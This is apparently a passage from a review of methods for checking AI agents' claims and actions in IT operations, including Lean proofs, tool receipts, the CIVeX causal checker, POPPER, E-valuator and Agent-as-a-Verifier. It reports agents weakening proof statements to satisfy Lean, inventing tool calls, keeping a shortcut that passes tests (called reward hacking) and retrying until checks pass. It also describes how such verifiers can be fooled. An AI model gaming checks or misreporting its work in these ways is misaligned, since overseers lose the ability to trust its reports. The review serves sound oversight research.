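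Zhang and colleagues also found that Lean's error messages can mislead an agent. Access to them raised the share of valid translations by 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points came from translations that failed the test of meaning. An agent can satisfy Lean by changing the statement. EG-VAR prevents this at the proof stage by fixing the goal before the model starts the proof, so the model can repair its argument but not weaken the claim.

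A valid proof also does not show that an explanation written beside it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a user gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of a true statement and asked the model to write it in Lean. The model returned a different, correct proof. If an agent attached a Lean proof to an incident report, an engineer would still have to check the reasoning in the report's prose.

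### What operations teams would gain

An auditor can recheck an EG-VAR answer without rerunning the model. The company supplies the Lean file, the exact versions of the library and rules, and the log of tool calls. The auditor runs Lean and the script that lists the axioms. The active part of the library has about 1,000 lines, so a specialist could read all of it.

This recheck covers the derivation but does not query the source again. The script identifies tool outputs by the names of their axioms and can't verify that a tool returned those values. An auditor who doubts the values needs the log and a preserved copy of the data. The design therefore protects a company from false claims by its own model much better than it protects outsiders from a company that falsifies tool outputs.

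The main drawback is that each source needs its own rules. One table of country populations needed 63. Ren argues that a company would write the rules once and reuse them for many claims, and that databases and programming interfaces with well-defined data types would need fewer. The argument is reasonable, but the main test used 120 tables with one question each, so it did not measure how much work reuse would save. Every test also used only one table at a time. The checkout investigation would need several sources, which may disagree about the time or use different names for the same server.

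Simpler methods may be enough when a team mainly wants to know whether the agent reported its tool results accurately. In Basu's (2026) *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, the runtime signs a receipt for each tool call with a key the model cannot access. Code then compares the agent's statements with the receipts, which takes under 15 milliseconds per response. On test responses into which Basu had deliberately inserted errors, the code caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of misreported counts. When the agent states an inference, the code checks that the premises exist but not that the conclusion follows from them.

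*Beyond fabrication* (2026) compared fixed code with a language model at tracing numbers in AI-written papers back to recorded outputs. The code certified about half of the numbers that people could trace. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 97% of them, but 11 of the 102 numbers it accepted were not traceable. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable. A team could automatically release the numbers that both accept and send the rest to a person, without formalizing any source.

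EG-VAR is better suited to figures that a company reports repeatedly from stable tables and for which a calculation error would be costly. Of the 120 test questions, 86 asked for a count, an average or a sum, 32 asked for the largest or smallest value or the item that had it, and none asked for a cause.

In the checkout case, EG-VAR could prove the failure rates of the servers with and without the new setting. As with PRIME, inferring a cause from the difference between those rates would require a rule that someone wrote beforehand, and Lean would not check whether the rule is a good one.

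## CIVeX: testing whether an action will cause its intended effect

EG-VAR's tool outputs alone cannot prove an agent's prediction that restoring the old waiting time will fix the checkout. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) describes a checker that tests such predictions before the agent may act. The checker uses the standard methods of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions.

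### How readily agents act on correlations

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would warn users that a correlation may not be causal. It used six scenarios about companies adopting AI, each with a correlation that had a plausible rival explanation. In one, employees wrote reports 40% faster after their firm adopted AI, but workflow improvements made at the same time could explain the gain.

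Each model answered each scenario ten times as an academic question about causal relationships and ten times as a request for management advice, for a total of 480 responses. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation. Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of the academic responses were cautious, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% of the advice responses. Almost all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge the matter. In the other five, the user wanted a recommendation or help presenting one, and only 1 of the 200 advice responses was cautious.

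The models could evidently spot the problem, because 71.4% to 100% of the incautious responses became cautious when Okumura asked them to reconsider their advice from a causal perspective. The academic prompt also mentioned causal relationships, so the experiment partly measures whether a model raises the issue unasked. Models still need to do this in operations, where an engineer usually asks how to fix the checkout. All the prompts were in Japanese, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored every response, including its own. Okumura separately scored 50 of Opus's responses and agreed with it on 90%, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain drops of more than 80 percentage points.

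Agents also have trouble when they can run experiments. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes ACED-Bench, which simulates production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output has fallen. An agent has about 25 controls and can run 15 experiments. Each experiment either measures 400 units as they are or changes the controls on 400 new ones. The agent then recommends a repair and explains the cause of the fall. An answer passes if the repair achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the explanation scores at least 0.8 out of 1.

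The systems have nine causal structures, and in each one a repair chosen from correlations alone fails. In one, a repair based on the data would turn the right control the wrong way. In another, a control raises the reported output but not the real output. On 54 systems, GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%, averaged over three runs. Sol's individual runs ranged from 22% to 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models passed in less than 4% of cases.

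The leading models failed at different stages. In its first run, Opus tested an effective control on its own in 59% of cases. The GPT-6 models did so in more than 90%, but they tried a working repair in at most half of cases, mostly because they lacked a second control or the right dose. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes.

A script without a language model repaired 52.8% of all 540 systems, about the same as Astra's 53% on the smaller set. It ranked the controls by their correlation with the output, then tested the top three in both directions. Correlation can therefore be a useful screen, in the sense of You's model, if an experiment follows. Chen and colleagues assigned the controls' roles at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses or data centres did not help the agents. They might do better on familiar systems, but *CausalGame* (2026) reports that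 correlations also misled 30 leading models in 14 simulated scenarios.

### From a causal graph to a verdict

CIVeX stands between the agent and the tool that would carry out its action. It works in five steps.

1. **Take a causal graph.** The graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effect. A two-headed arrow between the action and the outcome represents a hidden confounder, meaning one that is missing from the data. CIVeX does not learn the graph from data, so someone has to supply it and commit to it beforehand.
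2. **Turn the action into a query.** If T is the action and Y the outcome, the query is E[Y | do(T = 1)], the average outcome if someone carried out the action regardless of circumstances. The ordinary average E[Y | T = 1] covers past cases in which someone chose to act, and those cases may have been unusual. The effect θ is E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)].
3. **Check identifiability.** An effect is identifiable if the graph and the existing data are enough to calculate it without an experiment. CIVeX looks for recorded confounders that it can adjust for, or for a recorded intermediate step that carries the whole effect.
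4. **Estimate the effect.** CIVeX calculates the effect and a lower confidence bound. At the 95% level, the bound will be higher than the true effect in at most 5% of repeated samples.
5. **Issue a verdict.** The table shows the four possible verdicts.

| Verdict | Conditions |
|---|---|
| EXECUTE | The effect is identifiable, the lower bound reaches the required benefit, and the cost is within the limit |
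| REJECT | The effect is identifiable, but the lower bound is too low or the cost too high |
| EXPERIMENT | The effect is not identifiable, but the action is reversible and its cost is within the limit |
| ABSTAIN | The effect is not identifiable, and the action is irreversible or too costly |

CIVeX also rejects malformed and forbidden actions, and lets an agent read data or run calculations without this test.

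Adjustment means comparing actions taken under similar conditions. Suppose the shop's logs cover 100 busy hours, when 6% of checkouts fail regardless of the waiting time, and 100 quiet hours, when 0.5% fail. Engineers used the one-second wait in 80 of the busy hours and 20 of the quiet ones, and the five-second wait in the rest. The failure rate then averages 4.9% with the one-second wait and 1.6% with the five-second wait. The shorter wait looks harmful in these averages, but the two settings have the same failure rate when busy and quiet hours are compared separately.

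To adjust for traffic, CIVeX would weight each level of traffic by how common it is overall:

E[Y | do(T = t)] = Σ P(z) × E[Y | T = t, Z = z]

The sum runs over the traffic levels z and gives 3.25% for either setting, so the effect is zero. This works only because the logs record traffic. If the engineers had reacted to something unrecorded, the same adjustment could leave a large bias.

REJECT applies both to actions with an estimated loss and to actions with an estimated benefit whose lower bound is below zero. More data might justify the second kind, so the verdict does not necessarily mean that an action is harmful.

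CIVeX issues a causal certificate with each EXECUTE verdict, containing the graph, the assumptions, the argument that the effect is identifiable, the estimate, the lower bound, a hash of the data and a limit on the risk. An auditor with the same data can repeat the calculation. Like PRIME's stored rules, the certificate shows which assumptions the checker used but does not establish that they are true.

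### The database index example

An index is a lookup structure that lets a database find rows without reading a whole table. It speeds up searches but slows down writes, because the database has to update the index too. In Rovai's example, an agent proposes adding an index to save time. The numbers of searches and writes influence both whether a team adds an index and how much time it saves. The graph shows both numbers as recorded confounders and has no two-headed arrow.

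After adjusting for them, CIVeX estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower bound of 2.85. The lower bound is above the required benefit of zero, and the stated cost of 0.05 is below the limit of 0.5, so CIVeX returns the verdict EXECUTE.

Suppose that teams often installed faster disks when they added an index, and that nobody recorded the disks. The graph then needs a two-headed arrow between the index and the time saved. The same calculation would give 3.10 and 2.85, but CIVeX would not run it, because the effect is no longer identifiable. It would return EXPERIMENT if the index was cheap and easy to remove, and ABSTAIN otherwise. The lower bound does not account for the disks because it allows only for sampling error. With more data it would move closer to 3.10, even if the disks had produced the entire saving.

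In an experiment, someone assigns the index to databases at random, so the disks no longer influence which ones get it. CIVeX then drops the two-headed arrow and runs again on the new data.

Database companies already have simpler ways to test an index. Microsoft's *Automatic tuning overview* describes a service that creates the index, checks performance for 30 minutes to 72 hours, and removes the index if it brings no significant gain. A shift in traffic could distort this before-and-after comparison. *AIM* (2026) describes a system that can replay production traffic on a copy of the database. Engineers with such a system can compare performance under the same load, so they have little need for a causal graph to test an index.

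### Results on simulated operations

Rovai tested CIVeX on 1,890 simulated proposals to change indexes, restart services, migrate data, manage caches, retain logs or alter code branches. About half of the proposed actions were harmful. Any hidden confounding was moderate in 1,050 cases and adversarial in the other 840, where Rovai set it to make harmful actions look beneficial and beneficial ones look harmful.

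A method's utility score rises when it executes a beneficial action or refuses a harmful one, in proportion to the size of the effect. The score falls by the full size of the effect when the method executes a harmful action, but by only 30% of it when the method refuses a beneficial one. The table shows false executions, which are harmful actions that a method carried out, as a share of all cases.

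| Method | False executions, moderate | Utility, moderate | False executions, adversarial | Accuracy, adversarial | Utility, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the effect | 0% | 2.90 | 0% | 100% | 2.76 |
| CIVeX | 0% | 2.29 | 0% | 84.9% | 2.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning step by step | 0.2% | 2.28 | 0% | 65.2% | 1.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning step by step | 2.3% | 2.08 | 1.0% | 72.2% | 1.82 |
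| Claude Opus 4.7, one-word answer | 5.7% | 1.87 | 10.2% | 74.6% | 1.57 |
| Rule that trusts the correlation | 0% | 2.90 | 28.3% | 24.0% | −0.27 |
| Refusing everything | 0% | 1.43 | 0% | 45.5% | 0.99 |

Under adversarial confounding, CIVeX reached 81.1% of the best possible utility, compared with about 36% for refusing everything, but it missed 28% of the beneficial actions. Under moderate confounding, it missed 40% of them, while the rule that relied on the correlation made no mistakes. Whether CIVeX is worth using therefore depends on how often a company's logs are misleading. Rovai built the adversarial cases to mislead, so they don't show how common such cases are in real operations.

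The models that reasoned step by step had the same graph and a summary of the data that included the adjusted estimate. Their instructions gave the lower-bound rule and two worked examples. Opus nearly matched CIVeX under moderate confounding but abstained too often under adversarial confounding, where an experiment would have settled the question. Sonnet sometimes executed harmful actions despite the instructions. Both models are now outdated, so newer ones may narrow the gap.

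All of CIVeX's advantage under adversarial confounding came from experiments. When Rovai replaced EXPERIMENT with ABSTAIN, CIVeX's utility fell to 0.99, the same as for refusing every action. In the simulation, CIVeX immediately received data from a perfectly randomised trial, and the score did not penalise it for running one. A real trial takes time, and if the action is harmful, some servers or customers suffer harm during the trial that the count of false executions does not include.

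None of the comparison methods ran an experiment on every reversible action. Such a rule would probably have matched CIVeX under adversarial confounding, where CIVeX approved nothing without an experiment. The graph is more useful when adjustment is enough, because the company can then skip the experiment.

Even with zero false executions in 1,890 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.16% if the cases were independent. But Rovai generated them in seven batches, and recommends counting each batch as one observation when generalising. By that very cautious measure, up to 43% of batches could contain a false execution.

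### The IHDP and ZOZO data

Rovai also tested CIVeX on a dataset that combines real background data from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a US trial, with simulated outcomes. CIVeX had to decide whether to give a treatment in each of 7,470 cases. It approved 10 of the 487 harmful treatments. Its correct approvals made up 93.4% of all cases, compared with 93.5% for a system with perfect knowledge. This is good evidence that adjustment works when the data include every confounder, as Rovai assumed in the graph. However, CIVeX could also run simulated experiments that returned the true effect, and without them correct approvals made up 88.3% of cases.

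The ZOZO dataset comes from an online fashion shop that chose some recommendations with a learning algorithm and others at random. The random recommendations show how popular each item really was, so Rovai counted an item as safe to promote if its click rate in them was above average. A method that relied on clicks from the algorithm's recommendations approved 16 of 48 items, half of them wrongly, while CIVeX made no wrong approvals.

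The published percentages for ZOZO imply that 27 of the 48 items were unsafe and that CIVeX classified exactly 27 items correctly. Since it made no false executions, it must have refused every item, including the 21 safe ones. The abstract's claim that CIVeX comes within 0.1 percentage points of perfect knowledge on both datasets is therefore true only of IHDP. The ZOZO result shows that CIVeX can refuse actions, but not that it can recognise a beneficial one in real data.

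### What the 5% limit covers

Rovai proves a limit on false executions:

P(EXECUTE and θ < 0) ≤ α

Here α is 5%. CIVeX executes an action only if the lower bound is at least zero. If an executed action is harmful, its effect is below zero and therefore below the bound. By the definition of the bound, the effect falls below it at most 5% of the time.

This result limits how often CIVeX both approves an action and turns out to be wrong, but not the share of approved actions that are harmful. The paper's main text makes this distinction, though its abstract and appendices describe the result as a limit per execution.

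If an agent makes 1,000 proposals that are all slightly harmful, about 50 could pass, and every executed action would be harmful. The table shows how the share of executed actions that are harmful depends on the quality of the proposals. It assumes the worst case, in which 5% of harmful actions pass, and that 80% of beneficial ones do.

| Harmful proposals out of 1,000 | Harmful actions executed | Beneficial actions executed | Share of executions that are harmful |
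|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 400 | 6% |
| 900 | 45 | 80 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 100% |

Companies face the same problem with A/B tests, which show two versions of a web page to randomly chosen customers. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) recommend a formula in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* for estimating how many statistically significant improvements are false. The answer is about 22% if only one idea in ten works and each useless idea has a 2.5% chance of passing the test by mistake. Kohavi and colleagues point out that a company with many past experiments can estimate its own success rate. An operations team could do the same for its agent's proposals. If nine in ten were harmful, the team would have to lower α from 5% to about 0.5% to keep harmful actions to 5% of those executed. An agent also gets another chance to pass each time it resubmits a rejected proposal with new data, a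 problem that sequential statistical tests can address.

The proof also assumes that acting on one unit doesn't affect another, and that the data contain comparable cases with and without the action. Both assumptions often fail in operations. Servers that flood a shared payment service with repeat requests violate the first, even in a randomised trial. The second fails if nobody has shortened the waiting time before, because the logs then contain no record of what usually follows.

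### When the graph is wrong

The most important assumption is that the graph is correct. CIVeX checks for hidden confounders only by looking for a two-headed arrow in the graph. If whoever drew the graph left that arrow out, CIVeX treats the recorded data as sufficient. In the sale scenario, a graph without the sale or the traffic could lead CIVeX to certify that reversing the configuration change will help.

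Rovai's original test of faulty graphs did not cover this mistake. It replaced recorded confounders with a two-headed arrow, so the graph still marked the confounding. CIVeX made no false executions in that test, but the share of cases in which it correctly executed an action fell from 32.4% to 17.9%.

Leaving out the warning is much more dangerous, as Rovai found in *Who Verifies the Graph?* (2026). Deleting a single two-headed arrow raised false executions from zero to 15.3% of cases, and 91% of the actions that CIVeX executed were then harmful. A small randomised trial before each certified execution brought false executions back to zero. But CIVeX still wrongly rejected 97.1% of the beneficial actions before they reached the trial.

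### Who could supply the graph

Rovai suggests that experts draft the graph and check it against data from past interventions. The company would then keep signed, dated versions and review them whenever the data shift. CIVeX includes none of these steps, and they could take more work than the checker itself.

Some of the arrows are easy to obtain. Request traces show which services call one another, and configuration files show which settings each service reads. The confounders are harder to find because they are often people's reasons for acting. In the sale scenario, an engineer shortened the waiting time because the load was rising, and a map of the services would not show that reason. Change tickets might show it if engineers and agents recorded why they made each change.

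A language model could read the tickets and suggest arrows, but there are reasons not to let it decide which ones are real. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality*, found that models' causal judgments changed with word order and irrelevant details in the text. They also argue that some favourable results in earlier studies came from prompts that contained the answer. They propose using a model to guide the search for a graph and statistical tests on data to decide which arrows to keep. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) similarly proposes that a model answer yes-or-no questions while a separate program weighs the candidate graphs.

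Wu and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments. They argue that models predict each word from the words before it, which isn't how a causal graph breaks down a probability distribution. But any probability distribution over text can be broken down word by word, so it doesn't follow that a model cannot represent causes.

If experts disagree about the causal graph, CIVeX can take several graphs and use the lowest of their bounds. If the effect is unidentifiable under even one graph, CIVeX calls for an experiment or abstains. The tests of CIVeX used one graph at a time, so they don't show how often such disagreement would block useful actions.

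### What refutation tests add

CIVeX stops once it has an estimate and a bound. *DoWhy* (2020) describes a software library for causal inference that adds a further step, in which analysts try to refute the estimate. Four of its tests are:

- **Placebo treatment.** Replace the action with a random variable. The estimated effect should fall to about zero.
- **Random common cause.** Add a random variable as if it were another confounder. The estimate should hardly change.
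- **Data subset.** Repeat the calculation on a random part of the data. The estimate should again hardly change.
- **Unobserved common cause.** Simulate a hidden confounder that is related to both the action and the outcome, and see how far the estimate moves.

These tests can expose calculation errors and unstable results. *DoWhy* (2021) explains that the data-subset test checks only the estimate, not the graph. The first three tests can all miss a real confounder. Suppose an analyst blamed the one-second wait for the failed checkouts without adjusting for traffic. The false estimate would pass all three tests. A randomly generated setting would show no effect, because it is unrelated to traffic. Adding an irrelevant variable would not change the estimate, and a random half of the hours would have the same bias as the full data.

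In *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving*, Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use refutation tests to check whether estimated effects are stable. They do not claim to establish real-world causes.

The test with a simulated hidden confounder is more useful for a decision about a live system. It can show how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the verdict, though not whether one exists. If CIVeX's certificate included that figure, an engineer could compare it with known events. In the checkout case, the certificate might show that a doubling of traffic would be enough to explain the failures. An engineer who knew about the sale would then have good reason to ask for a trial before reversing the change.

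## Checking without exact rules: POPPER, E-valuator and Agent-as-a-Verifier

PRIME, EG-VAR and CIVeX all need someone to write rules or draw a causal graph before the agent starts, and nobody has done this for an unfamiliar failure. An engineer would then usually ask what else should be true if the diagnosis were right, and check whether it is. POPPER, E-valuator and Agent-as-a-Verifier each automate some of this work, and each relies on a language model for judgments that the earlier systems based on fixed rules.

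### POPPER and e-values

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER. The system is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that experiments can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. POPPER starts from a hypothesis such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2". It then tries to refute the null hypothesis, in this case that the gene does not regulate the production of this immune protein.

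1. **Design.** An agent proposes a test whose result should differ depending on whether the null hypothesis is true. It sees how the data tables are laid out, but has to choose the test before analysing their contents.
2. **Relevance.** A separate call to a language model scores how strongly the test bears on the hypothesis, and POPPER discards tests with low scores.
3. **Execution.** Another agent writes and runs the analysis. It reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect.
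4. **Combination.** A formula converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones. POPPER accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches a threshold, and gives up after a fixed number of tests.

An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, someone who starts with a dollar and keeps betting everything has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The threshold for rejecting the null hypothesis at error level α is therefore 1/α.

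At a 5% error level, the threshold is 20. Suppose three tests give e-values of 4, 0.8 and 7. The running product is 4, then 3.2, then 22.4, so POPPER stops and accepts the hypothesis. The second test slightly favoured the null hypothesis, which lowered the product but didn't end the investigation. Multiplying the e-values is valid only if each one averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given all the data used before it.

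The conversion formula is e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ a constant between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.5, the three e-values correspond to p-values of about 0.016, 0.39 and 0.005. A single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach an e-value of 20, which is much stricter than the usual 0.05. In return, the agent can stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. If it instead ran up to three independent tests and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, it would accept a false hypothesis about 14% of the time.

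### How often POPPER was right

Huang and colleagues set the error level at 10% and used Claude Sonnet 3.5 unless stated otherwise. They tested hypotheses from DiscoveryBench, which covers several sciences, and hypotheses about genes that might regulate interleukin-2. The table shows the share of false hypotheses that each version accepted and its power, which is the share of true hypotheses it accepted.

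| Version | False accepted, DiscoveryBench | False accepted, interleukin-2 | Power, DiscoveryBench | Power, interleukin-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Plain ReAct agent | 7.8% | 0% | 38.3% | 1.0% |
| POPPER with Claude Haiku 3.5 | 23.0% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 83.5% |

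The last row shows how much the result depends on the model. The mathematics was the same, but the weaker model ran bad tests. All these models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians also each tested two interleukin-2 hypotheses. Their error rate and power did not differ significantly from POPPER's, and POPPER was 9.7 times as fast. The comparison covered only 18 tasks, so it could have missed a large difference.

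For operations, the main weakness is how the researchers made the false hypotheses. They randomly shuffled the columns of real datasets, which removes every relationship in the data, including misleading ones. The error rates therefore measure how often POPPER mistakes chance for an effect, but not how often it mistakes a confounded correlation for a cause.

One of the paper's own examples shows the danger. The design agent proposed testing whether the activity of the gene GRAP2 correlates with that of interleukin-2 across tissues. It then reviewed and approved the proposal, reasoning that there would be no such correlation if GRAP2 did not regulate interleukin-2. But two genes active in the same immune cells would correlate even if neither regulated the other, because some tissues contain more of those cells than others.

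### What breaks the guarantee

POPPER's proof assumes that every test is relevant, meaning that its own null hypothesis is true whenever the main one is. In the checkout case, the main null hypothesis is that the shorter waiting time did not affect failures. A test of whether errors rose after 14:02 breaks the assumption, because the sale would also have raised them. With enough data, that test alone could push the product past the threshold. Comparing servers with and without the new setting is a relevant test if both groups get similar traffic.

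The relevance check is supposed to catch such mistakes but is somewhat lenient. It rated about 85% of a sample of proposals as strongly relevant, while three of the researchers gave that rating to 77%. A good proposal can also be executed wrongly. In one case, POPPER was testing whether a gene called RAB39A regulates interleukin-2. It planned to test whether variants near the gene affect related immune traits, but the execution agent instead looked up whether variants affect the activity of RAB39A itself. The agent reported the tiny p-value it found, and POPPER wrongly accepted the hypothesis.

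Dependent data can break the guarantee even if every test is relevant. For example, when the null hypothesis is true, a test might give an e-value of 5 in one case out of five and 0 otherwise. The average is 1, so the test is valid. If an agent runs it twice on the same data under different names, the product is 25 in one case out of five, and the error rate is 20% instead of 5%. This mistake is easy to make with telemetry, because one overloaded service disturbs dozens of metrics. Slow minutes also tend to cluster, so a test that treats minutes as independent gives p-values that are too small.

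The 5% limit fails if an agent reruns an analysis until the p-value is small, or abandons a losing sequence and starts again without counting it. Like CIVeX's limit on false executions, the limit also doesn't control what share of the accepted hypotheses are false, so Huang and colleagues warn against treating them all as true discoveries. They suggest stricter thresholds when testing many hypotheses, but leave evaluating such methods for later.

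POPPER's final summary should also distinguish a refuted hypothesis from one that lacks evidence. It instructs the model to answer "False" whenever the tests fail to reject the null hypothesis. An operations team should read "False" as "not established", because POPPER missed more than a third of the true hypotheses.

### E-valuator: when to stop a run

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies similar mathematics to deciding whether to stop an agent partway through a task. A verifier, such as a language model that estimates the chance of success, scores the run after each step. E-valuator turns those scores into a decision while controlling the rate of false alarms, in which a run is flagged that would have succeeded.

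Stopping every run whose estimated chance of success is below 1% can stop a large share of the runs that would have succeeded. Suppose the verifier accurately estimates a 0.5% chance of success for 99% of runs and a 50% chance for the rest. About half of the runs that would succeed are then in the low-scoring group, and the rule would stop all of them.

E-valuator instead compares the scores so far with those of earlier runs whose outcomes are known. At each step, it estimates how much more typical the scores are of failed runs than of successful ones:

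M = P(scores so far | run fails) / P(scores so far | run succeeds)

If these probabilities were known exactly, M would be an e-value and the threshold could be 1/α. Because they are estimates, E-valuator sets the threshold using a separate group of successful runs. It records the highest M reached in each run, then picks a threshold that few of the runs exceed.

The method therefore needs calibration data, meaning past runs with scores and known outcomes. With the settings that Sadhuka and colleagues used, a 5% limit on false alarms requires at least 116 successful runs to set the threshold and about as many more runs to estimate M. A few hundred calibration runs were enough on a mathematics dataset, but the results varied more with 100.

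E-valuator kept false alarms within the chosen limit on all six datasets, which covered mathematics and question answering. In one test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several look-ups, E-valuator flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones with the limit set at 40%. Using the verifier's scores directly flagged 84% of failing runs but also 60% of successful ones. On the mathematics dataset, stopping runs early kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens.

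A 40% limit is far too loose for most companies, and it applies to false alarms, which are less dangerous than missed failures. In the HotpotQA test, 22% of failing runs still got through. Sadhuka and colleagues note that users can swap the two hypotheses to limit missed failures instead, which would better suit an agent that changes live systems.

E-valuator's guarantee holds only while new runs resemble the calibration runs. The experiments split each dataset at random, so they don't show what happens after conditions change. A new model, a new tool or a redesigned service could shift the scores and push the false-alarm rate above the limit, and E-valuator has no step to detect this. A company would have to recalibrate after each change, using incidents whose true causes it knows. It could create these incidents by breaking a test system on purpose, but real incidents may not resemble them.

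### Agent-as-a-Verifier: executed checks and a certificate

E-valuator uses only scores, so an engineer can't learn from it what is wrong with a run. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces evidence someone can inspect. The system divides the work among six language-model roles that don't share a conversation. Ordinary code coordinates the roles and computes the verdict.

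1. **Extract claims.** One role turns the finished run into a graph of claims, with links from each claim to those that depend on it. This happens before any check, so the results cannot influence which claims it lists.
2. **Set obligations.** Another role lists the conditions that would establish each claim. For the final claim, it sees only the task and a description of the system before the run, so the agent's own account cannot make the task easier. A critic looks for cases that meet every condition although the claim is false, or fail one although it is true.
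3. **Run checks.** One role proposes a procedure for each obligation, such as a test or a symbolic calculation, and another runs it on the files or system that the agent left behind.
4. **Review the evidence.** A further role judges whether the check was adequate and whether it ran as planned. A crash or a failed review never counts as a pass.
5. **Issue a certificate.** Code combines the results into one of five verdicts: Verified, Supported, Partial, Unverified or Refuted. The certificate includes the claims, obligations and evidence, so another person can rerun the checks.

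The system also separates what the agent's log shows from what is true of the finished work. A log entry that reads "all tests passed" is not enough to establish whether the delivered program meets an obligation.

Sun and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line software tasks for agents. The verifier had to pick the best of five recorded runs for each of 89 tasks (445 runs in total). At least one run was correct for 86 tasks, so 86 was the highest possible score. The verifier picked a correct run for 80 tasks. A method that used the same model to score each run's written record did so for 74, and the best published version of that method did so for about 78.

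The choice of run mattered in only 36 tasks, because in each of the others the five runs either all passed or all failed. A task also counted as a success if any of the runs tied for first place was correct, which favours a system with five verdicts over one with fine numerical scores. The experiment supports executed checks, but their margin over the best alternative was small, and checking a run took tens of minutes, compared with seconds for scoring.

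The verifier can also send objections to an agent while the agent works. With the verifier, the number of solved tasks rose from 63 to 73 of 87 on Terminal-Bench, from 8 to 11 of 12 on a sample of FrontierMath problems, and from 37 to 45 of 50 on a set of security tasks. The verified runs took about ten times as long, so some of the gain may come from the extra work. On the first two benchmarks, if an agent tried to finish without a certificate, the system sent it back up to three times, then let it stop. A company that wanted a binding checker would have to withhold answers that lacked a certificate.

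### A counterexample that the benchmark missed

One task asked for a fast program to find the largest eigenvalue λ of a matrix A and the matching eigenvector v, which satisfy A × v = λ × v. One solution got full marks on the official tests, but the verifier refuted it.

The solution used a shortcut for 2 × 2 matrices that subtracts one matrix entry from the eigenvalue. After trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found a matrix with entries of about −5.4 × 10²³ alongside entries smaller than 1. The two numbers in the subtraction were so close that the computer rounded them to the same value and got zero. The resulting vector didn't satisfy the equation, with 0.53 on one side and 0 on the other. The official tests had checked only one ordinary matrix of each size, and the speed test didn't check the answers.

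Sun and colleagues call the solution reward hacking, which means satisfying a test without doing the task properly. The agent's own stress test had shown a failure of this kind, and the agent kept the shortcut anyway. This could also be an ordinary bug that the agent didn't fix. Either way, anyone can rerun the counterexample and see the failure without trusting the verifier's opinion.

The system still made mistakes when it chose the wrong thing to check. In a database recovery task, it tested the agent's result against the database the agent itself had repaired, so it verified a wrong answer. It also refuted a correct video program because the program imported a standard Python module that the instructions did not list.

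These software tasks yield a finished product that a verifier can inspect and run repeatedly, but a checkout outage does not. The verifier could query the logs, but it would still need an experiment or a sound comparison between servers to test the causal claim.

### Consistent reasoning can still be wrong

Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, has a model judge the reasoning itself, without running any checks on data. The method is called Recursive Causal Audit. A model gives a causal verdict with its reasoning, and a judge that does not know the correct answer checks four things:

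- The response contains all the required parts, such as the main variables and assumptions.
- Those parts do not contradict each other.
- The verdict follows from the reasoning.
- When the user has pressed for a particular answer, the verdict does not rest on the user's opinion alone.

If the answer fails, the model gets the judge's criticism and tries again, with instructions to be more sceptical. After several failures, it also has to state what evidence would change its verdict.

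The audit addresses a real problem, because models sometimes identify a confounder in their reasoning and then endorse the causal claim anyway. It would reject a checkout report that described the sale as a rival explanation but still blamed the configuration change. However, Chang says that consistent but incorrect reasoning passes, so the audit would accept a consistent report that never mentioned the sale.

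Retrying also weakens the check. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of bad answers, an agent with five independent attempts would get a bad answer through about 23% of the time. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) argues that retrying until a check passes selects for answers that satisfy the check, which may not measure what people think it does. The paper's example is a portfolio-management program with no language model. Bypassing the program's runtime check did not visibly change the results, so good results were not evidence that the check was working.

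### Whether a second model shares the first one's mistakes

All these systems use a model to check work that often comes from another model or the same one. If both have learned the same misconception, their agreement is little evidence that the work is correct. Several measurements from 2026 support this objection.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

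effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

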